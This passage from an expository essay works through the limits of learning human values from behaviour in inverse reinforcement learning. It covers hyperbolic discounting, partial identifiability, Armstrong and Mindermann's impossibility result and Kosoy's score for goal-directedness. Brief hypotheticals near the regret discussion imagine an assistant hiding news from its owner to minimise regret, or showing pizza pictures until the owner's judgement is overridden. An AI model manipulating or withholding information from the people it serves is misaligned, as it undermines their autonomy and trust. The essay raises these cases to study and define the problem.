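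The two models can lead a learner to different conclusions about which option a person prefers. Suppose one restaurant serves a single dish worth 1, and a street nearby has three cafés worth 0.5 each. Ignoring discounting, a Boltzmann-rational teacher with β = 1 goes to the street about 38% of the time. A maximum-causal-entropy teacher with α = 1 goes there about 65% of the time, because the street leaves more options open. A learner that observed the second teacher but assumed Boltzmann-rationality would conclude that the cafés were better than the restaurant by about 0.6, when they are worse by 0.5.

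### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Random mistakes average out as data accumulate, but mistakes that always go in the same direction do not. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

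Their remedy is to build particular biases into the behavioural model. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of something that arrives after a delay d by

1 / (1 + k × d)

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and beats $100 in 30 days, which feels like $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

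This can reverse the conclusion about takeaways. Suppose a takeaway is worth 3, all of it tonight, and cooking is worth 4, all of it tomorrow, when there are leftovers and money in the bank. With k = 1, cooking feels like 2 this evening. The takeaway seems better by 1, so an owner who is otherwise Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 orders on 73% of evenings. But the takeaway is worse by 1 in the owner's undiscounted values, so accounting for discounting changes the advantage inferred from the same 73% from +1 to −1.

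Choices that people make in advance can help to tell these explanations apart. Evans and colleagues give the example of two people walking across a small town to eat. Alice heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and stops for a doughnut when she gets close. She is naive, meaning that she expects her later self to keep her present priorities. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning that she foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An owner who deletes the delivery app on Sunday is behaving like Beth, which suggests that the week's takeaways don't reflect what the owner values most.

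People may also act on false beliefs. For example, Beth may have taken the longer route to reach a noodle shop that she didn't know had closed. Evans and colleagues let the learner consider many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise at once. The learner uses Bayes' rule to give each combination a probability proportional to how plausible it was beforehand times how likely it makes the observed choices. In one case, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once, with a detour on the café trip. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café.

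Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% also thought that the person preferred the café. This is weak support, because with a margin of error of 7 points either way, the result is consistent with an even split. The results were clearer in another experiment, where 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and had chosen the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the routes. Other participants, who had no such background, more often explained the routes by false beliefs or ordinary preferences. Agreement with onlookers shows only that an inference seems natural to people. The walkers were invented, so there were no real preferences to check the inference against, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses.

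Standard methods assume that people plan all the way to the end of a task. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the number of steps a person looks ahead vary with the situation. In tests on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway, the share of new actions that the model predicted correctly rose from 0.549 to 0.647 on the road and from 0.629 to 0.718 on the motorway. But the inferred reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method. The gain seems to come mainly from a better account of how people plan, so it is not much evidence that the learner has now inferred their values correctly.

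Adding biases makes the behavioural model more realistic, but there is no natural point at which to stop adding them. Skalse remarks that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The learner also has to identify which departures from steady, patient planning are mistakes. Treating hyperbolic discounting as a mistake is a normative assumption, and an owner who really cares more about tonight than tomorrow could reasonably object to it.

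### Teachers who are still finding out

An owner who has just moved to a new town doesn't yet know which restaurants are good, so some early choices will be experiments and some will disappoint. A learner that interprets these choices the same way as later ones will draw wrong conclusions about what the owner likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study two models of a teacher who improves with practice.

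The first assumption is that the teacher has no regret in the long run. Over T evenings, the teacher earns at most f(T) less than they would have by always making the single best choice, and f(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per evening shrinks towards zero. If the owner keeps mixing takeaways and cooking at 73 to 27 forever, the two must be equally good, because otherwise the owner would keep losing the difference on a fixed share of evenings. But if the owner cooked on the first 27 evenings and has ordered ever since, takeaways are probably the better choice. The order of the choices matters here, whereas the fixed Boltzmann model uses only the totals.

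A very simple learner, which assumes that the teacher's most recent choice is best, does well with such a teacher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on this assumption loses at most 1 + f(T) in total over T evenings, compared with the best single choice.

They also prove that no learner can reliably find out how good the other options are. If the owner orders from the same restaurant every night, the owner has no regret whether the other restaurants are all just as good or all terrible. An algorithm's estimate cannot be close to both reward functions, however many evenings the algorithm observes. The learner therefore has no basis for choosing another restaurant if the favourite closes.

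The other model allows stronger conclusions because it assumes more. The teacher is Boltzmann-rational about their current estimates of the rewards, and the total error of those estimates also grows more slowly than T. The learner can then calculate rewards from the frequencies p(a) of the teacher's choices:

R(a) = [ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions] / β

This fixes the average reward at zero. With the 73 takeaways and β = 1, ordering gets a reward of about 0.5 and cooking about −0.5. If the teacher's total error grows like √T, the learner's average error shrinks like 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about four times as many evenings. The bound applies only once the teacher has tried every option, and it is much looser if the teacher rarely chooses some of them.

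This result still requires a known β and a teacher whose estimates approach the truth. An owner who has wrongly believed for thirty years that they hate cooking does not meet the second condition.

### Limiting the size of the mistake

Perhaps someone can say how badly a teacher might be doing without explaining why. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only a declared limit ε on how far each teacher falls short:

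(best achievable reward) − (teacher's reward) ≤ ε

The learner keeps every reward function for which this is true, and these functions form the feasible set. Kim and colleagues scale rewards so that they are never negative and add up to 1 over all combinations of situation and action. Without a fixed scale, ε would be meaningless, because halving all the rewards would also halve the shortfall.

In the takeaway example with ε = 0.1, if takeaways are better by some amount g, the owner loses g on 27% of evenings, so 0.27 × g is at most 0.1 and g is at most about 0.37. If cooking is better by g, the owner loses g on 73% of evenings, so g is at most about 0.14. The advantage of takeaways over cooking therefore lies between −0.14 and 0.37, so the learner cannot determine which option is better.

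Data from more teachers can narrow this range. Suppose a second person orders a takeaway every night, and their shortfall is at most 0.02. Cooking can then be better by at most 0.02, so the range shrinks to between −0.02 and 0.37. Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set never grows as the learner adds teachers. They also show that it can come close to the set for an optimal teacher in two cases. In the first, some mixture of the teachers' behaviour is nearly optimal and their declared limits are small. In the second, no teacher has to be near optimal, but the teachers must cover enough different behaviour and the declared limits must be nearly exact.

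Both proofs assume that the declared limits do not rule out the reward functions the learner is looking for. Setting ε too low may make the learner discard the true reward function, while setting it too high makes the learner keep almost everything. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which two standard methods stay wrong by a fixed amount while the error bound for their own method is as small as one likes. This is an advantage, but the cases were built to show it, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the standard methods fail in practice.

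Kim and colleagues call their approach model-free because it uses no probability rule for the teacher's choices, but it still needs an assumption about the teacher. To set ε, someone must know how far a person falls short of their own values, which is close to what the learner is supposed to discover. That may be possible for robot operators whose work a supervisor can measure. It is harder for a family at dinner, especially as the method also assumes that all the teachers share one reward function.

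### What remains open when the model is right

Even if the behavioural model is exactly right and the learner has unlimited data, several reward functions can fit equally well, a problem known as partial identifiability. An extreme example is a function that gives every outcome the same reward. Every behaviour is optimal under this function, so it is always in the feasible set of Kim and colleagues, but it cannot help an assistant choose a dinner.

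The scale of the reward function often remains unknown. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same, so an optimal teacher reveals nothing about scale. A Boltzmann-rational teacher does reveal it, but only if the learner knows β, because doubling the rewards and halving β produces the same behaviour. An unknown scale is harmless for an assistant with one owner, since the ranking of policies stays the same. It matters if the assistant has to weigh the owner's evening against a partner's, or against a £20 delivery charge whose penalty in reward it learned separately.

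Adding a constant to the reward is similar. In a task that never ends, adding 5 to the reward at every step adds 5/(1 − γ) to every policy's value, where γ is the discount factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if the assistant can end the task, the added reward favors taking longer, and the assistant may spend hours on a job that should take ten minutes.

A less obvious change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, called its potential, with 0 for situations that end the task. Then, for every step from a situation s to the next situation s′, replace the reward R by

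R + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole sequence of steps, the potential added on arriving in a situation cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. This leaves only −Φ of the starting situation, which is the same whatever the teacher does. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that changing the reward this way never alters which policies are best. Skalse notes that they also showed that any other way of adding to the reward alters which policies are best in some environment.

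For example, suppose the owner's reward is −1 for loading the dishwasher tonight and 3 for having clean dishes tomorrow, and γ is 0.9 per day. Loading is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, and leaving the dishes is worth 0. If the situation "dishwasher loaded" is given a potential of 100, the reward for loading becomes −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, and the reward the next morning becomes 3 − 100 = −97. The total is still 89 − 0.9 × 97 = 1.7. An owner with the new function would get a large reward for loading the dishwasher and a large penalty when the dishes are clean, but would behave exactly like the first owner.

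Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how far different kinds of data can identify a reward function. If the teacher is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, two changes to the reward function leave the behaviour the same: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a restaurant's food arrives hot half the time and cold the other half. A reward of 1 for hot food and 0 for cold averages 0.5, as does −1 for hot and 2 for cold. If the owner can only choose whether to order, both functions predict the same choices. The same two changes also leave the behaviour of a maximum-causal-entropy teacher unchanged.

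An optimal teacher leaves more reward functions possible, because any reward function with the same best actions in every situation fits the teacher's behaviour. Even this result assumes that when several actions are tied for best, the teacher takes each of them some of the time. Otherwise the learner cannot tell whether the owner never cooks because cooking is worse, or whether cooking is equally good and the owner just never chose it.

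### When the ambiguity does harm

Whether this matters depends on what the assistant will do with the learned function. Skalse and colleagues propose checking whether all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same answer to the question at hand. If they do, the learner can pick any of them.

If the teacher is Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy, every reward function that fits the data ranks all policies in the same order in the environment where the learner collected the data. As long as nothing about that environment changes, the assistant can adopt the function that highly rewards loading the dishwasher and will still run the dishwasher on the right nights.

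Data from an optimal teacher are enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but in nearly every environment they do not determine how the other policies rank. This is a problem when the assistant cannot follow the best policy, perhaps because its training stopped early or a safety rule forbids part of the policy. An owner who always turns off the bath in time shows that letting it overflow is worse than turning it off, but the learner cannot tell whether a flood would be a nuisance or a disaster. An assistant needs that information to choose between a small risk of flooding and a cold bath.

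Changes in the environment can do harm even when the teacher is Boltzmann-rational. The owner's original function and the shaped function both fitted the owner's behaviour perfectly. But suppose the owner has a discount factor of 0.9 per day and the engineer makes the assistant more patient, with a factor of 0.99. By the original function, loading the dishwasher is now worth −1 + 0.99 × 3 = 1.97, so the assistant should load it. By the shaped function, loading it is worth 89 − 0.99 × 97, or about −7, so the assistant leaves the dishes in the sink.

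The same can happen when the discount factor stays the same but actions have different effects. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for hot food and 0 for cold, and the learner has inferred −99.5 for hot and 100.5 for cold. If hot and cold food are equally likely, both functions give ordering an expected reward of 0.5. If the restaurant starts delivering hot food 51% of the time, the expected reward becomes 0.51 under the true function but −1.5 under the learned one, so the assistant may stop ordering even though the food has improved.

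Skalse proves that this problem is general. Suppose the learner's data leave open how reward is divided between outcomes, and actions have even slightly different effects in the new environment. Then there are always two reward functions that fit all the old data but differ in the new environment by almost as much as his measure of distance allows. They cannot both be close to the true function, and the learner cannot tell from the old data which one to avoid. A mismatch in the discount factor has the same effect if the data leave potential shaping open, unless the teacher's actions do not affect what happens next.

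These are worst cases. A learner that prefers modest numbers would not assign −99.5 to a hot dinner, and might do well in the improved restaurant. But that preference is a further assumption about the owner's reward function, so anyone giving a guarantee has to state and defend it. One can also restrict the form of the reward function. Skalse and colleagues note that their result on changed effects relies on letting the reward depend on the outcome of an action, as well as on the action and the situation in which the teacher takes it. The result involves moving reward between outcomes, which is impossible if the reward doesn't depend on the outcome.

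They also suggest collecting data in more than one environment. If the owner chooses between cooking and a restaurant whose food arrives hot half the time, the learner can find only the average value of ordering compared with cooking. If the owner also orders from a restaurant whose food arrives hot 80% of the time, the learner has two averages and two unknowns. Given β, it can then work out how much a hot dinner and a cold one are each worth compared with cooking, and those values will still hold for a third restaurant whose food arrives hot more or less often.

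## Whether behaviour can confirm the assumption

Ordering from two restaurants can show the learner what a hot dinner is worth to the owner only if the learner already knows that the owner is Boltzmann-rational and knows β. If the learner could infer both from the same observations, nobody would have to guarantee that a theory of the owner's behaviour is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot confirm the assumption. Several reward functions can fit the data even under a single behavioural model, which is called partial identifiability, and if the behavioural model is also unknown, every reward function fits.

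### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the foresight, laziness and bias that lie between wanting something and doing it. It plays the part of the behavioural model. If π is the person's policy, a pair explains the person's behaviour when

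p(R) = π

The learner in this setting already has the person's complete policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so further observation cannot help it.

Any reward function, even one by which the owner loves kitchen fires, can be paired with a planner that produces the owner's actual policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. An owner who loves fires but plans so badly that they put out every one therefore fits the observations as well as an owner who fears them.

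Three of these odd explanations are very simple. In the first, the owner is indifferent to everything, so every reward is 0, and the planner returns the owner's usual policy whatever the reward. In the second, the owner is perfectly rational and earns 1 point for doing exactly what they do in each situation and 0 for anything else. Under this explanation, the owner wanted to burn the toast on Tuesday. In the third, the owner is anti-rational and always chooses the worst action, losing 1 point for what they do in each situation when anything else would have lost them nothing.

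The takeaway example also has an anti-rational version. With β = 1, ordering on 73% of evenings meant that takeaways were better by about 1. With β = −1, the same behaviour means that takeaways are worse by about 1 and that the owner tends to choose the worse option. Both versions predict a takeaway on 73% of evenings, so observing another hundred evenings would not help to choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann extend this to plans with many steps. Their negative planner, −p, reverses the sign of every reward and then plans exactly as p would. Giving it the reversed function −R restores the original signs, so the pair (−p, −R) always produces the same policy as (p, R). Every sensible account of an owner therefore has a counterpart in which the owner wants the opposite and acts very effectively to avoid it.

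An assistant cannot protect itself against this by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose that under one function the best policy averages 0.9, the worst −0.7 and the assistant's 0.3, so the assistant's regret is 0.6. Under the reversed function, the best policy averages 0.7 and the assistant's −0.3, so its regret is 1.0. The two regrets always add up to the gap between the best and worst averages, here 1.6, so at least one of them is 0.8 or more.

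It is hard to say what justifies a learner in ruling out the possibility that a person secretly wants a kitchen fire, even though nobody believes this of their neighbour.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A learner can use it to assign starting probabilities, halving an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. This method does not work here, although it makes learning possible in many other problems where every hypothesis fits the data.

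Suppose the simplest explanation of the owner takes 10,000 bits. A program that contains it can run the planner on the reward function to get the owner's policy, which might take 20 more bits. Turning the policy into any of the three odd explanations also takes few bits. For the perfectly rational owner, the program only has to add "give 1 point for doing this and 0 for anything else". If that takes 30 bits, the odd explanation needs at most 10,050 bits. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. The mirror image of any explanation is also about as long as the original, since only the signs differ.

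The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code, but researchers have no agreed definition of one. The assumption seems safe for ordinary languages, where a program that finds the largest number in a list is no longer than one that finds the smallest. However, small differences in length matter when each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If lengths can differ by 10 bits, one explanation could still start out about 1,000 times as probable as another.

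Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the true explanation is more complicated than the odd ones, but they do not prove it. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to include how strong each bias is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The owner's policy already contains the behaviour, but not a judgement about which part of it is error. People make that judgement differently. A 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a particular judgement about the owner's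 errors seems to add information that is not in the policy.

This conjecture may be wrong. If an owner's behaviour comes from a short list of wants and a few habits of planning, the true explanation may be the shortest description of that behaviour. But it would be at most a few bits shorter than the odd explanations, so a learner that relies on simplicity would still have no good reason to choose it.

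Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent owner is still among the simplest explanations, and so are the other two if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent owner, whose rewards are all 0, while limiting only the planner's favours the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex might still allow an owner who is indifferent on some days and gets a point for every action on the others.

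### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People regularly judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These are normative assumptions, which Armstrong defines in the essay *Normative assumptions* as assumptions that distinguish between two planner–reward pairs with the same policy. No observation can distinguish between such pairs.

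Armstrong also concludes that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, rather than a means of discovering it. One reader objected that this presupposes there are no independent facts about values. Someone who believes in such facts could accept the mathematics and treat the assumption as a guess about them. Whoever has to give the guarantee is in the same position either way, because observing the reward function's owner will not show whether the guess is right.

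Armstrong's main example uses regret in the everyday sense, the feeling of wishing that things had turned out differently. Someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. Write a for the extra reward of having the sword rather than the phone, b for the reward of saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" after getting the sword, and c for the same difference after getting the phone. The person chooses only the words, so a rational speaker must have

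b ≥ 0 and c ≤ 0

and an anti-rational speaker must have the reverse. Neither condition says anything about a. The learner has found out what the person likes to say about the gifts, but not which gift they prefer.

If expressions of regret are truthful, then a ≥ 0, so the person likes the sword at least as much as the phone. This doesn't rule out an anti-rational speaker who likes the sword, wants to hide it and always fails. Armstrong therefore lets the person do something to make the sword more or less likely. If they try to get it and then say they are glad to have it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational in both their actions and their speech. A planner that is rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech is still possible, but it is more complicated and looks worse after each new variation of the experiment. Occam's razor, which was no use by itself, is therefore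 useful when combined with a normative assumption.

The same assumption would help with the takeaways. If the owner says "I wish I'd cooked" on most mornings after a takeaway, the learner can conclude that cooking is probably better, even though the owner cooks on only 27% of evenings. But an owner who loves takeaways and likes to sound disciplined would say the same thing on the same mornings. The learner could read the owner's diary or listen to what they tell their friends, but these are also behaviour, and a fondness for sounding disciplined can explain them too.

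The assumption is also sometimes false. People thank a formal but beloved relative for a present they dislike, and one of Armstrong's readers imagined a person who regrets every choice. Exceptions can cover these cases, but if the list gets complicated, it again becomes hard to tell values from biases. Armstrong suggests asking people when their regret is genuine and assuming that their answers are correct. That is another normative assumption, and the experiments on self-report give some reason to doubt it. He also warns that an assistant relying on regret alone might simply minimise regret, for example by keeping its owner from hearing about the party they missed.

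Normative assumptions also affect what counts as manipulation. Suppose an assistant keeps showing its owner pictures of pizza until the owner orders it every night. The owner may still be rational and really want pizza after seeing the pictures, or the owner's reward function may be unchanged and the assistant may have overridden their judgement. Both accounts predict the same orders. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret. They admit that this definition has no natural zero point, so an assistant that merely fails to make its owner perfectly rational also counts as overriding them.

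Looking inside the person might reveal more than watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but she calls in both cases. If Alice were a program, reading the code would show whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. In a brain, someone first has to decide which activity represents an estimate of winning. Identifying that activity would be real progress, since it can be checked against the cards and Bob's manner, but some interpretation would remain.

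### Scoring explanations by how well they account for purpose

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy disagrees that behaviour cannot reveal a person's goals. She accepts that any policy is perfect according to a utility function that rewards exactly that policy. (A utility function here gives a number to a whole history of actions and observations, rather than to one step.) Her remedy is to score each candidate utility function U by

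K(shortest policy that serves U at least as well as π) − K(U)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and π is the person's policy. To judge how well a policy serves U, one takes the average over possible worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. The highest score that any utility function achieves measures how far the policy behaves like an agent with a goal, and the functions at or near that score are the candidates for the person's real one.

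Suppose the owner's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, and the goal "a tidy home with plenty of visitors" takes 300. If the shortest policy that achieves this goal as well as the owner does takes 5,000 bits, the score is 5,000 − 300 = 4,700. The contrived function that rewards exactly what the owner does has to include the whole policy, so it takes about 10,000 bits. The owner's policy earns the maximum reward under this function, so the shortest policy that does as well takes at most 10,000 bits, and the score is at most about 0.

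Kosoy makes this argument about the contrived function, and the formula also rules out the other odd explanations. If the owner is indifferent to everything, every policy does equally well, including a very short one, so the first term is close to 0. If the owner wants an untidy, lonely home, a short program that never cleans or answers the door does better than their actual policy, so the first term is again close to 0.

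Kosoy's proposal does not contradict the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple pairs does not identify the true one, and Kosoy adds a preference for explanations in which people are good at getting what they want. Her rule gives different scores to explanations that predict the same behaviour, so it is a normative assumption by Armstrong's definition. Its advantage over a list of human biases is that it is a single general rule that can be stated in one line of a proof.

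However, a general rule may get particular people wrong. For example, a smoker may wish to quit but go out in the rain every night for cigarettes. This policy serves the goal of smoking very well, and adding "likes to smoke" to a utility function takes few bits, so the measure may treat the addiction as a value.

A reader of the agenda also objected that a very effective agent could get a low score. The score of a policy cannot be much higher than the length of its description, and a program that searches through all possible plans can be very short, even though it takes an enormous amount of computing time. Kosoy replied that she was aware of the problem and expected this version of the measure to be only a toy model. A realistic version would use a measure of complexity that takes computing time into account.

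It is also unclear whether the measure leads to one utility function or many. Kosoy conjectured that it leads to essentially one for an ideal agent, which maximises expected utility over all computable worlds. If the same policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, then according to the conjecture, close to any given history one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A reader asked whether one could change the utility of something the agent never does, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". For example, if an agent never burns letters, changing the utility of every history in which it burns them to 0 gives it no reason to start, because utilities lie between 0 and 1. Its policy is therefore ideal for both functions. The learner can tell that the agent does not prefer burning letters, but not how bad burning them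 would be.

In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader gave a counterexample about the agent's actual behaviour. Two utility functions both increase with the number of steps for which a history repeats the same action and observation, but in different ways. Under certain assumptions about which worlds are likely, always repeating the action is ideal for both. This policy is too simple to get a high score, so a conjecture limited to high-scoring policies might survive, though the reader suspected it would not. Kosoy lists possible repairs and says that other versions of the conjecture may be true. There is not yet a theorem showing that the measure identifies a person's utility function.

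Even a repaired conjecture would apply to ideal agents, which no assistant can help do better. Kosoy recognises this. She expects the utility function to be more or less exactly recoverable only as the score goes to infinity. At any finite score, errors in the inferred function might cancel out whatever the assistant gains by pursuing it more effectively. She proposes giving the assistant other advantages over the person, such as a faster computer, so that it can improve on someone who is already close to ideal given their own resources.

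Kosoy also points out that nobody has a person's complete policy, because others can observe what the person does but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. It also isn't obvious where behaviour begins, since one could count muscle movements, signals at the surface of the brain, or even inner speech. She hopes to count some of a person's inner life as part of the policy, which brings her closer to Armstrong and Mindermann's idea of looking inside.

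### Whether people have a reward function to be found

Both sides of this argument assume that people have values to find. Kosoy answers those who doubt this partly with her view that people disown their irrational habits. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she also argues that alignment is a normative problem from the start. Calling an AI system "safe" or "good" presupposes that people have more or less well-defined values, and asking which system to build presupposes that people can choose according to those values. Someone who denies that people have values therefore cannot say what a bad assistant would be doing wrong.

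This is a good reply to the claim that people have no values, but it does not show that their values form a reward function. A person can be sure that burning down the kitchen is bad without being able to rank every pair of careers, friendships and holidays.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, challenges this further step. The paper describes how researchers following rational choice theory came to define values as preferences, an approach that now dominates alignment research, often under the name "reward" or "utility". Supporters of this approach already acknowledge difficulties in inferring preferences from behaviour, handling preferences that change and combining those of different people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think there are more fundamental problems, because some values may be incommensurable (not measurable on a common scale) and a rational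 person need not maximise expected utility. They propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have agreed on.

An owner may be unable to choose between a job abroad and staying near their elderly mother, and still be unable to choose when the job's salary rises by £100. If the two options had been exactly equal in value, the extra £100 would have settled the choice. This suggests that the owner has no single number for the value of each option. Someone on Kosoy's side could answer that the owner does have these numbers but is so unsure what they are that £100 is too little to make a difference.

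Behaviour cannot resolve this disagreement either. An owner who chooses in circles may have a perfectly consistent reward function and a bad planner, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any policy is compatible with any reward function. Inconsistent choices therefore do not prove that the owner has no reward function, unless one also assumes something about how well the owner plans. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) neither affirms nor rejects the claim that maximising expected total reward captures everything people mean by goals. Instead, it sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the claim to be true, which gives sceptics and supporters something specific to debate.

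Kosoy does not think philosophical argument alone can settle the dispute. She prefers to begin with the simplest model, a person with one utility function, and extend it if it proves inadequate. A person might, for instance, consist of several agents with different goals, although she suspects these could cooperate and act as one. This is a sensible way to develop a theory, but an engineer who needs a guarantee now cannot wait for the outcome. If some of the owner's values are incommensurable, a regret bound is still meaningful for choices the owner can rank, such as a clean kitchen over a burnt one. For other choices, there is no best policy to compare the assistant's policy with. Agreed standards for household assistants avoid this problem, but people have to write the standards and vouch for them.

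### What past behaviour implies about new situations

Even if the learner knows a person's reward function and knows that they act optimally, it may be unable to predict what they will do in a new situation, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much the learner can predict. They were writing about AI agents, but their argument also covers a person who meets their conditions, because they make no claim about what happens inside the agent.

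The setup favours the observer, who can see the agent's situation, its decisions and how much utility results. The agent chooses whatever its own model of the world predicts will be best, and it is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer wants to know what the agent will do after something in that environment changes.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. A good outcome follows the first treatment 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything the observer has seen. In one model, the first treatment now works 20% of the time and the second 80%.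 In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The AI could believe either model, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

They also prove exactly when the observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest case, each outcome is either good or bad, and the change fixes a variable Z at the value z. The observer can be sure that the agent will not choose option B if there is another option A for which

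P(good outcome and Z = z, given A) > P(good outcome and Z = z, given B) + P(Z ≠ z, given B)

The left side is the worst case for A, in which every occasion when Z had another value would have gone badly after the change. The right side is the best case for B, in which all those occasions would have gone well.

For example, suppose the owner's partner is at home on 90% of evenings. When the partner is at home, 90% of takeaways make for a good evening, compared with 20% of home-cooked dinners. The partner then starts working from home and is there every evening. The chance of a good evening is now at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with a takeaway and at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28 with cooking, so the learner can predict that an optimal owner will not cook. But if the partner used to be at home on only 30% of evenings, the chance is at least 0.27 with a takeaway and at most 0.76 with cooking. The learner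 then cannot rule cooking out, because the partner may have been away on the evenings when cooking together would have gone well. The owner may know this even though the learner has never seen it happen.

Because the theorem is an "if and only if" statement, no other analysis of the same data can do better without a further assumption. A behavioural model that has predicted every evening so far may therefore fail on the first evening after the change, even if the owner is perfectly rational and the learner knows exactly what the owner values.

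## What a wrong assumption costs

Since observation cannot confirm a behavioural model, the model will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. A guarantee can still hold if a small error in the model causes only a small error in the learned reward function. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse says that inverse reinforcement learning may be feasible if the two errors are roughly proportional, but he thinks researchers should probably give up on it if they are not.

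Misjudging β only rescales the learned reward function, which is harmless for an assistant that has one owner and nothing else to weigh against that owner's reward.

Other errors are expensive. Suppose the owner orders groceries every week. One click repeats last week's order, which is worth 0, while putting together a new order is worth 0.5. Out of habit, the owner acts as if repeating were worth 1 more than it is. With β = 1, the probability that the owner repeats the order is

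exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0.5)) ≈ 0.62

A learner given the correct β but no model of the habit infers that repeating is better by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. It therefore repeats the order every week and loses 0.5 each time. The owner repeats it in only 62% of weeks, for an average loss of about 0.31 per week. The learner does worse than the person it learned from, and more data increases its confidence in the wrong conclusion.

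The loss stays at 0 until the habit adds more than 0.5, then jumps to 0.5. If the habit adds 0.4, for example, the new order still looks better by 0.1 and the assistant chooses correctly. In general, if a habit distorts the apparent difference between two options by h, the assistant loses at most h on each choice, because it chooses wrongly only when the true difference is no bigger than h.

### Errors that leave the best policy alone

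Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors do no harm. The learned reward function must have the same best policies as the true one under their weaker standard, and must rank all policies in the same order under their stricter one. They assume the learner has unlimited data, and it must meet the standard whatever the teacher's true reward function is.

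A learner that assumes an optimal teacher cannot tolerate any error by either standard. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error by the weaker standard. It finds the best policy if the teacher takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, even if the teacher doesn't follow the exponential formula. For example, an owner who picks the best dinner 60% of the time and otherwise chooses at random meets these conditions.

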